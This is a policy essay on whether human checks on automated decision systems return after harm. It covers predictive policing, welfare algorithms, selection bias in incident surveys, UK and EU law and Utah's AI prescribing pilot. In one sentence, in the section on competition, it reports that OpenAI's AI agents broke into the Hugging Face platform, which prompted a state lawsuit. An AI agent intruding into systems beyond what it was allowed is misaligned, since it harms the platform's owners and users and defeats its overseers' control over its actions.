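PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur, shows how a product can survive after some cities drop it. Dozens of American police departments used it, and some but not all abandoned it, as Johnson and colleagues note. Los Angeles stopped using it in April 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June. The company changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. In 2023 SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and its own software for directing patrols, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired some of its patents.

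Accuracy does not explain why the technology survived. In 2023 *The Markup*, a news organisation, compared 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with police records, and fewer than half of 1 per cent matched a reported crime. The company's new name and the sale did not undo the decisions in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz, so PredPol is better evidence that local reversals fail to spread than that they fail to last.

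### What Britain changed

British law used to restrict solely automated decisions in the same way as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed most of this restriction. A deployer can now automate such a decision on almost any lawful basis, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

In return, since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required deployers to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The earlier law already gave people a right to human intervention in many cases, but a machine can now make more decisions before anyone asks for it. For these decisions, Britain now offers human involvement afterwards instead of requiring it by default. As Green points out, many people will lack the knowledge or means to ask.

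The exemption for decisions with meaningful human involvement gives deployers a reason to describe a nominal check as a real one. Rubber-stamping a decision does not legally count as meaningful involvement, but the person affected can't easily find out how long an official spent on the case.

Public authorities may face a further obligation. In a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to inform himself before deciding. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore check both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. This would bring British law closer to Green's demand for evidence. But courts mostly let the authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiry. The duty would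 not apply to private firms.

### When should a check end?

Ending a check is sound if the machine is now good enough that the person adds more errors than they remove, or if the check never worked. The New York Stock Exchange gave the second reason when it dropped Rule 80A. In either case, someone other than the deployer should be able to examine the evidence and restore the check.

Metro comes fairly close to this standard. Engineers had identified the fault behind the 2009 crash, an independent commission used its power to refuse permission, and operators still drive by hand often enough to be able to take over from the computer. The overruns show that the computer is worse than people at one part of the job, which is a good reason to keep improving it but not to give up a system that doesn't pass red signals.

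New Orleans is closer to a loss of control. The council changed its policy because crime had risen, and the police then exceeded the council's limits. Britain's change is harder to classify because it lets a lender with a well-tested model stop asking staff to approve each result, which may be right, but gives an employer with an untested model the same freedom.

Average error rates are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Thousands of Metro's track circuits were working on the day the one near Fort Totten failed to detect a train. In April 2026, Metro's board backed a plan that could remove operators from Red Line cabs as early as 2033, at a cost of nearly $1 billion, according to ABC News. The plan includes platform barriers to keep people off the tracks. No operator would be in the cab to brake, as operators did in 2005, so the trains would need an independent way to detect a train that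 the track circuits missed, as BART's trains have. If the commission later wanted operators back, Metro would have to train them first.

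## Do the known cases overstate how often checks come back?

Known cases probably do overstate how often regulators restore human checks. A court order leaves a public record, but a harmful system that keeps running may leave none, so cases where checks returned are easier to find than cases where they didn't. This is selection bias, which arises when the way researchers pick cases is related to the outcome. It affects the main surveys of abandoned systems and any comparison of famous cases such as Robodebt. But some reversals also go unrecorded, particularly inside private firms, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

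### What the surveys counted

Redden and colleagues looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Between February and September 2020 they asked researchers and campaign groups for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61 cases. Governments stopped 31 of these systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, though some police forces may have tried the technology first. Banning an unused system doesn't return any decisions to people, so at most about half of the 61 can be reversals.

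Of the 31 systems in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had attracted critical media coverage. The survey also counted the factors behind all 61 decisions, and a system can have more than one factor.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
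| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Of the 19 cases counted as "legal action," nine were city council bans and ten were lawsuits or formal complaints. The most common factor was doubt about whether the system worked. Officials may be more willing to give up an ineffective system than an unfair one, or they may find ineffectiveness easier to admit.

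The list can't show whether public ownership makes reversal easier, because the researchers searched only the public sector. It also can't show whether bad press helps, because it leaves out the systems that stayed in use despite bad press.

Johnson and colleagues partly avoided the second problem. They studied 24 systems that had been abandoned and 16 that were still running, so the two groups can be compared. They found candidates through three incident databases, expert contacts and web searches, and deliberately looked beyond the United States and Europe. They then chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents for a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. This is a sensible way to study how campaigns unfold, but it means 24 out of 40 is not a success rate.

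The choice of cases may also exaggerate how much sooner consumer products were withdrawn than systems used on people unaware of them. An American eating disorder charity announced the end of its chatbot two days after an activist posted its harmful diet advice, while Arkansas's care algorithm lasted three years. But chatbots withdrawn within a week are better documented than those that give slightly bad advice for years.

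A newer survey, *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), started from a much longer list, the AIAAIC Repository, which is a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. The repository had 2,109 entries in October 2025, and in 143 of them the recorded response included a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". The researchers removed entries that didn't concern an AI system, or where the deployer had only changed the system or had brought it back. That left 91 cases, or 4.3 per cent of the repository. In 77 of the 91 cases, the deployer had abandoned the system after putting it into use. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in about two in five of the 91.

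One survey has an abandonment rate of 60 per cent and another has 4 per cent, but neither measures how often people regain control of a decision. The first rate is high partly because the researchers wanted well-documented campaigns. The second may be too low, because a repository built from public reports can miss what a deployer does after news coverage ends, and because some entries involve no system that anyone could withdraw.

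The surveys also share cases. Johnson and colleagues used the AIAAIC Repository as one of their sources. Their list and the case studies by Redden and colleagues both include SyRI and PredPol. Johnson and colleagues also cover Arkansas, Idaho and England's exam grades, and Redden and colleagues cover Robodebt and Michigan. A pattern that appears in several of these lists may therefore come from the same few episodes.

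### How much can documentation distort the rate?

Suppose 1,000 automated systems have done harm and people regain control of 8 per cent of them. Suppose also that journalists and researchers document 80 per cent of the reversals but only 20 per cent of the other cases.

| | Reversed | Not reversed | Total | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful systems | 80 | 920 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Documented systems | 64 | 184 | 248 | 26% |

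Anyone who studied every documented case would conclude that reversal is about three times as common as it is. Finding more cases by the same methods wouldn't help. In general, if *r* is the true share of systems reversed, *a* the chance that someone documents a reversal and *b* the chance that someone documents any other case, then:

recorded share = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

The result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If researchers doubled their effort and found twice as many cases of each type, the recorded share would stay at 26 per cent. The next table shows the recorded share for different values of the true share and the ratio.

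| True share | Reversals half as likely to enter the record | Equally likely | 4 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| 8% | 4% | 8% | 26% | 47% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 63% | 81% |

A recorded share of 17 or 18 per cent could therefore mean that reversals are very rare or that they happen almost a third of the time.

Small differences at each stage of reporting can produce a ratio of four. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI caused it, and a record has to survive. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If a case that ends in court has an 80 per cent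 chance of passing each filter, its chance of appearing in the database is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. Another case with a 60 per cent chance at each filter has an overall chance of 0.6⁶, or 5 per cent, so the court case is more than five times as likely to appear.

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise warns that its sources are more likely to capture sudden, legally visible events than harms that build up slowly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors and reports that databases also over-represent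 large, English-speaking companies.

The distortion may change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI raises the number of reported incidents, but that each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says the second effect is probably much larger. If journalists kept covering court orders but reported ordinary harms less often, *b* might fall from 20 to 10 per cent while *a* stayed at 80. The recorded share of reversals would then rise from 26 to 41 per cent, and regulators would appear to be getting tougher even though their behaviour had not changed.

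### What else goes unrecorded

If cases where checks came back are harder to find than cases where they didn't, the known cases understate how often checks return. A bank that puts staff back in charge of loan refusals after a private warning from its regulator has little reason to announce it. Uber's return to human decisions is publicly known largely because drivers complained and an authority later fined the company.

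When an incident database lists no response, the deployer may have done nothing, or nobody may have recorded what it did. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the AI Incident Database, which resembles the AIAAIC Repository, had tagged responses for only 48 of its 962 incidents. Its editors had begun tagging responses only in 2023, and 97 per cent of the reports they tagged were not official responses from the developer or deployer.

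Evidence gets scarcer once a system is gone. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool because it could not reliably remove the tool's bias against women, but a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the effects failed systems leave behind, notes that almost nothing is known about whether the tool had a lasting influence on Amazon's hiring. In such a case, an outsider can't easily tell a full reversal from a partial one.

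Harms are harder to count when someone prevents them than when someone stops them after they have begun. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners and received 28 usable responses, which described 12 systems that the practitioners' organisations had abandoned and five that the practitioners thought should have been abandoned. Many of the 12 never reached users. Only one of the 17 cases involved legal or regulatory concerns, and technical difficulties were the most common factor. The sample is tiny and consists of volunteers, but it suggests that public records miss a whole class of decisions against automation. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to test a planned home care algorithm on 1,200 patients before the state used it. Johnson and colleagues found that publishing plans early sometimes leads a deployer to drop an algorithm before it harms anyone.

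Some organisations never remove the human check. They don't belong in the reversal rate, since they had no removal to reverse. But they matter to the competitive-displacement argument, under which pressure from rivals should force them to remove it. If most firms in an industry kept their checks for ten years, that would be good evidence against this prediction, but it would get almost no news coverage.

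Surveying systems too early creates another error in the same direction. If 3 per cent of harmful systems were reversed each year, 14 per cent would be reversed within five years and 26 per cent within ten. In a survey full of recent systems, most of the failures counted would later become successes. Australia's aged care tool counts as a failure today but may not in 2030. An early survey can also miss a relapse, as would have happened if one had counted New Orleans' facial recognition ban in 2021.

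The record probably overstates how often regulators order reversals, because almost all of those reversals are public. It may understate how often firms make them under private pressure. Nobody knows which error is larger for private firms.

### Why most reversals can have a lawsuit even if lawsuits don't help

Documentation can exaggerate the share of reversals that had a lawsuit while leaving the rate of reversal after a lawsuit intact.

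Suppose that people take 100 of 1,000 harmful systems to court and that 10 per cent of systems are reversed whether or not anyone sues. Suppose also that journalists document 90 per cent of the systems that go to court and 10 per cent of the others.

| | All systems | Documented systems |
|---|---|---|
| Went to court | 10 of 100 reversed | 9 of 90 reversed |
| Did not go to court | 90 of 900 reversed | 9 of 90 reversed |

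Half of the documented reversals involved a lawsuit, although only a tenth of all reversals did. A survey of reversals alone would make lawsuits look important. A survey that also included the systems still running would show the same 10 per cent rate in both groups, which correctly indicates that lawsuits made no difference. Likewise, 18 of 31 cancelled systems ended after a review or legal challenge, but that doesn't mean a challenge has an 18 in 31 chance of success.

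Even comparing systems that went to court with those that did not fails if documentation depends on the lawsuit and the outcome together. Suppose journalists document court cases as before, but outside court they document half of the reversals and still only a tenth of the systems that were not reversed. The record would contain 45 reversals among 126 systems that nobody took to court, a rate of 36 per cent, against 10 per cent for those that went to court. Lawsuits would appear to make reversal much less likely. This could happen in practice, since a lawsuit creates public documents whoever wins, while a system that nobody sues over may make the news only when it ends.

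### What a list of successes can prove

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) tests the claim that suppressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Researchers had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, found that all of them controlled labour, and inferred that this had contributed to their growth. Geddes rated labour repression on a four-point scale in a wide sample of developing countries and compared it with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the full sample, where slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, it accounted for 7 per cent, and the relationship was slightly negative.

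According to Geddes, a researcher who studies only the successes learns what they have in common but can't tell whether the failures have it too.

Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, defended studying only successes when testing whether a condition is necessary. Only a success without the condition can refute the claim that it is necessary, so the successes are the cases to check. Dion reworked a table of Latin American countries that Geddes had used to test whether foreign threats, measured by defeat in war, lead to social revolutions.

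| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war or loss of territory | Bolivia (defeat 1935, revolution 1952) | 5 cases |
| No defeat within 20 years | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | All other cases |

The five defeats without a revolution show that defeat is not sufficient for revolution, but they don't test whether it is necessary. Mexico and Nicaragua show that it isn't, if the table classifies them correctly. A looser definition of foreign threat could move both countries into the top row and remove them as evidence against necessity. Geddes objected that such a definition would also add dozens of threatened countries that had no revolution. Dion replied that these would matter only to a claim of sufficiency.

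*Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) points out that the same table of Geddes's data favours a third conclusion, that a threat makes revolution more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. Revolution followed one in six defeats, but only two revolutions occurred in the many cases without a defeat. Calculating these rates requires data on the cases without a revolution as well.

A biased list of cases in which regulators restored human checks can still show that a condition is unnecessary. One well-documented case without a lawsuit shows that a lawsuit isn't necessary, however many cases are missing from the list. But the list can't prove that a condition is necessary, since the missing cases may be the ones that lack it. Some necessary conditions are also unhelpful, because they are present whether or not regulators restore the checks. One example is a system that somebody can switch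 off.

### The cases and the five conditions

The table below compares the main cases. "No" under "Court" means no lawsuit is known to have come before the outcome. "Partly" under "No foreign rivals" means the firms competed with foreign ones mainly outside the regulator's territory. Repairs, such as a better formula, don't count as reversals, even when they helped the victims.

| Case | Public monopoly | Victim | Court | Slow domain | No foreign rivals | Outcome |
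|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversed |
| Michigan fraud findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversed |
| Detroit facial recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly reversed |
| Arkansas care hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reversed |
| Idaho care budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reversed |
| England's exam grades | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Reversed |
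| Australian benefit cancellations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Paused |
| Australian aged care tool | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not reversed so far |
| Washington Metro | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Reversed for 15 years |
| New Orleans facial recognition | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Banned, then loosened |
| Patriot missiles | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly reversed |
| Mortgage affidavits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nominal check made real |
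| Uber suspensions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reversed, cause unclear |
| UnitedHealth denials | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Cruise robotaxis | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Safety drivers required |
| Wuhan robotaxis | No | No | No | No | Partly | Permits frozen for about three months |
| Brokers' market access | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly reversed |
| Futures trading limits | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Proposal dropped |

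Some classifications are debatable. The US Army counts as a public monopoly because the troops it protects can't choose another air defence, although it faces enemy forces. The exam grades count as slow because teachers could assess students before the results came out. Changing either classification would not affect the main conclusions.

Human checks can return without a public monopoly, since regulators made competing mortgage servicers read their affidavits. They can also return without a court challenge, since England gave up its grading algorithm after only threats of legal action. Washington's return to manual driving shows that people can regain control in a fast domain. These three conclusions are fairly secure, and selection bias doesn't weaken them.

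The evidence on identifiable victims is weaker. China froze robotaxi permits without a reported injury, but only for a few months. Brokers regained control over their customers' orders, but through automatic limits, and New Orleans loosened its ban. Temporary or partial reversals can therefore happen without an identifiable victim. The five strongest reversals in the table (Robodebt, Michigan, the exam grades, Washington Metro and the mortgage affidavits) all had one.

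The five also had no foreign rivals. The Patriot case is the clearest reversal despite such a rival, but it was partial, came from a military command and faced no serious test in that war. The table therefore doesn't show that a regulator can fully and lastingly restore an expensive check when a foreign competitor can exploit the delay.

The sample doesn't show the opposite either. Even if one strong reversal in five had no identifiable victim, a random sample of five would include no such case about a third of the time, because 0.8⁵ = 0.33. The same calculation applies to foreign rivals. The sample also isn't random. Journalists seldom hear of harm without a named victim, so a reversal that followed such harm could easily be missing.

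Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee that human checks are restored. Arkansas and Idaho met all five and kept calculating people's care by formula, even after the plaintiffs had won in court. What a court can order and whether a human alternative is ready may matter more than the number of conditions a case meets.

This result depends on the definition of a reversal. If Arkansas and Idaho counted as successes, as they do for Johnson and colleagues, no case in the table would refute the claim that the five conditions together are sufficient. The stricter definition, which counts neither as a success, is better for this question because the competitive-displacement argument is about whether people regain control.

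The table is least useful for judging whether a condition makes reversal more *likely*. Three of the five cases that met every condition ended in at least a partial reversal, but these cases are well known because something unusual happened in them, so 60 per cent is no better an estimate than the survey's 24 out of 40.

### What a better dataset would need

Researchers would have to choose the systems before they knew the outcomes, which a register of automated systems makes possible. Redden and colleagues recommended that governments publish one, and noted that Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already did. Researchers could take a random sample of the systems in a register, follow each for ten years, and count how many lost a human check, did harm and got the check back. Private firms would need a register too, or a duty to answer a regulator's survey, because public registers alone would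 repeat the gap in the 2020 search.

Reports of harm should be mandatory and, at least in summary, public. The EU's AI Act requires some providers and deployers to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no authority has to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only the largest developers and the most serious incidents, and neither requires public disclosure.

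For each system, the dataset would need:

- the number of decisions it makes, so that a widely used system doesn't look more dangerous just because it causes more complaints
- the dates on which the human check ended, harm became known, anyone sued and the check returned
- the kind of check that returned, and how often the people carrying it out change a result
- the competitors at home and abroad, and whether the rule binds them
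- any later removal of the check

The dates would show whether a victim or lawsuit came before the reversal. They would also let researchers compare systems at the same age, so that a two-year-old algorithm isn't counted as a failure when compared with one that has run for a decade.

The sample would have to be large. If a condition doubled the chance of reversal from 8 to 16 per cent, researchers would need about 255 systems with the condition and 255 without it to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Separating the effects of five conditions that tend to occur together would take many more systems, and researchers would have to look deliberately for unusual combinations, such as a public system with a foreign rival.

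A cheaper method could at least estimate how many reversals are missing by comparing two incomplete lists, as epidemiologists often do with patients. If one list has 60 reversals, another has 40 and 12 appear on both, the first list includes 12 of the second list's 40, or 30 per cent. If it includes the same share of all reversals, there are about 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. The method assumes that the lists are independent. Two lists built from the same news stories will overlap too much and make the estimate too low, so one should come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as a confidential survey of compliance officers.

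## Will the same conditions hold for AI deployed in competition?

Robodebt did one job for one government. A general-purpose AI model, like those behind Claude and ChatGPT, can draft a contract, screen job applicants or run a computer network, and thousands of organisations may use the same model. The developer, which trains the model, is often not the organisation that deploys it. Whether the five conditions hold depends on who is using the model and for what. In most uses at the end of 2026, fewer of the conditions hold than in the welfare cases.

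### The five conditions in late 2026

Most deployers of general-purpose AI are private firms with competitors. A welfare office that uses the same model is still a monopoly, so the lessons of Robodebt and Michigan apply to it with little change. For competing firms, the mortgage case is the better guide, but regulators there could cover two-thirds of the market with 14 orders. A regulator that wanted human checks on hiring would have to supervise a huge number of employers. It could instead go to the few large developers, who could build in limits, such as a confirmation before any payment, but can't ensure that each customer has a competent reviewer.

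Some victims are easy to identify, such as a patient who receives the wrong drug, but others may never find out they were harmed. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, all ten reject about one good applicant in 10 million (0.2¹⁰). If all ten rely on one model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, they all reject one in five. Yet each of those applicants sees only ten ordinary rejections, and no employer's error rate has changed.

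A government can sometimes sue without such a victim. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is a harm to the community at large, so the state does not have to base its case on one person's loss. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Whatever its legal merit, that objection matters for competition because an injunction would bind only OpenAI,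 not its rivals.

Court challenges are therefore available, but they are slow, and AI deployed in competition often acts fast. An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as searching files and sending emails, without asking a person at each step. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, approval takes almost 17 hours. If only the 1 per cent of actions that are hard to undo need approval, it takes ten minutes. This resembles the limits that brokers set on automated trading and has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide beforehand which actions need approval. Exchanges could also cancel bad trades, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record.

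Foreign rivals matter more to developers than to most deployers. A hospital in Ohio does not compete with one in Shenzhen, but the developer of its software may compete with Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing and exporting the most capable models could let Chinese developers win the competition for foreign sales. Requiring reviewers to check a hospital's AI has little effect on the developer's sales abroad, but delaying the model itself may lose the developer customers in every country.

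### Ten doublings in one lawsuit

The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that rate continued, a three-year lawsuit would span ten doublings:

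36 ÷ 3.6 = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the plaintiffs sued, its successors could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by the time of the judgment.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Even a 10 per cent error would leave growth over three years between 550-fold and 2,200-fold. The horizons are less certain. The reanalysis also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

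It is much less clear that the trend describes ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares a projection based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projection implies that the best models in September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly than the projection between June and October. METR's own results also cast doubt on whether the trend covers tasks that need judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The factor of 1,024 is best read as applying to work that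 a computer can mark.

Evidence in a long lawsuit can go out of date. By the time a court rules on a model's error rate, the deployer will probably have replaced the model, and the ruling may be of little use in judging the new one. If the new model makes fewer errors, a human reviewer who would have improved decisions at the start of the case may make them worse by the end.

The thousandfold growth is in task length, which measures neither harm nor how many decisions a firm has delegated. Some laws can stay relevant as the software changes. A rule that a doctor must make any decision to refuse care applies to every version of an insurer's software, while an order to improve a particular formula, like the one in Idaho, goes out of date much faster. Courts can also act before a final ruling. In Arkansas a judge stopped the cuts for seven plaintiffs within two weeks, about an eighth of the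 time task length takes to double. The ten doublings are a reason for judges and legislators to specify who decides, because the software will keep changing.

### Dependence on one model and on all of them

Any system becomes harder to withdraw once other work depends on it. Johnson and colleagues found this with algorithms much simpler than a general-purpose model, which may handle a firm's customer service, accounts and programming at once. Developers may create this dependence deliberately. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give models away to sell related products and control the resulting dependence.

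Competition makes it easier to withdraw one model, because customers can switch to another, but this doesn't help if a regulator restricts every model of that type. A customer then has to rely on the staff it still has. If it stops hiring people who can do the work and a tenth of those remaining leave each year, 73 per cent are left after three years and 35 per cent after ten. England could abandon its exam algorithm in four days because teachers had already supplied grades, but a firm that has used AI for a decade may have no equivalent to fall back on.

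Competition creates a difficulty that the earlier cases did not have. Restricting one model at a time could favour its rivals, but restricting all competing models together could disrupt everyone who relies on them. A narrower rule avoids part of the problem by leaving the models running and requiring a person to make certain decisions. Deployers would then need to keep enough trained people, as Washington's Metro does with its train operators.

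### Two models withdrawn for 18 days

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take a leading model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government was concerned about cybersecurity, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

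The order did not return any particular decision to a person, and neither did China's freeze on robotaxi permits after the Wuhan failure. The government issued the order despite competition from China, and without a public monopoly, a known victim or a lawsuit. A short suspension evidently does not require those conditions.

The episode also influenced a competitor, OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, although Congress has not explicitly authorised it and the president's executive order of 2 June denied creating any such requirement. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary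 framework" for new models but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

This is good evidence that a government can act as quickly as companies launch products, but poor evidence that it would keep an expensive check in place, because 18 days gave foreign rivals little time to take customers. The secrecy also creates a risk that the mortgage settlement did not. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Mortgage servicers could accept slower foreclosures partly because their main rivals had agreed to the same published terms. An AI developer that can't see the terms has less reason to trust that its rivals face the same ones.

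Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, likewise objects that the June executive order relies on broad discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rule-making. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress pass a statute letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would make restrictions slower to impose but harder to abuse, and a future administration could not drop the power simply by losing interest.

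### Utah's temporary permission

Utah is removing a human check in stages. In a one-year pilot that ends on 5 October 2027, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
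| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a weekly sample |

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4 per cent, a physician would catch about four prescriptions in stage 1. In stage 2, about 20 patients would receive a prescription before a physician objected to it, which may be acceptable for an acne cream.

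*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. At $150 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time would use up that monthly fee. A company charging so little has a strong reason to reach stage 3 and to resist returning to an earlier stage.

Utah, however, can easily restore the ordinary rule, because it can end an agreement at any time for any reason, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, so the human check returns unless the state renews the company's permission. In Australia, by contrast, critics of the aged care tool need a majority in both houses of Parliament to restore an override. Utah also stops a company from advancing if it misses a safety benchmark. Companies must have insurance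 or their own funds to cover malpractice involving AI, and patients keep the right to sue.

The state has already refused one request to use this power. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board asked it to suspend an earlier pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that physicians were still approving every renewal and noted that the board's role was advisory. The argument was reasonable at that stage, but it will be weaker once physicians review only samples.

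Utah later tightened Doctronic's requirement for leaving the first stage from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medications. If there were ten equally common groups, the old rule would have required about 25 prescriptions in each. After 25 prescriptions without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 250, that limit falls to about 1.2 per cent. Even that would be high for a dangerous drug, and Utah has excluded controlled substances and removed two other drugs from Doctronic's list.

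Other states could copy the arrangement, but Utah has not yet shown that it would end a popular and cheap service after a serious error, which is the most relevant test. Federal law may also limit the arrangement. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system needs approval as a medical device.

### Delays, overrides and copies

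The European Union has postponed its most general requirement for human checks. Under its AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them, and deployers must assign trained people to do so. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, moved the start date for these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

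The first delay is 16 months, or more than four doublings on METR's measure. It fits the prediction that regulators hold off when they worry about competitiveness, but the European Commission also had a practical reason to delay, since the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The duties still have a start date, after which they will cover American and Chinese systems sold in Europe as well as European ones. Another postponement would be stronger evidence for the competitiveness explanation.

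The US federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs the attorney general to challenge these laws in court and attaches conditions to some federal funding, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). The order also seeks a federal law that would override state ones, with limits that an earlier draft lacked (the law firm MoFo, 2025). Another firm, DWT (2025), quotes the aim of winning "the AI race" and expects states to challenge any concrete steps.

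An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California and Colorado both adopted human checks on automated decisions in 2026 despite the order. A federal statute could override such state laws. If it set an equally strong national rule, the check would be easier to keep because firms would face the same costs everywhere. A statute that put nothing in their place would end the checks in every state at once.

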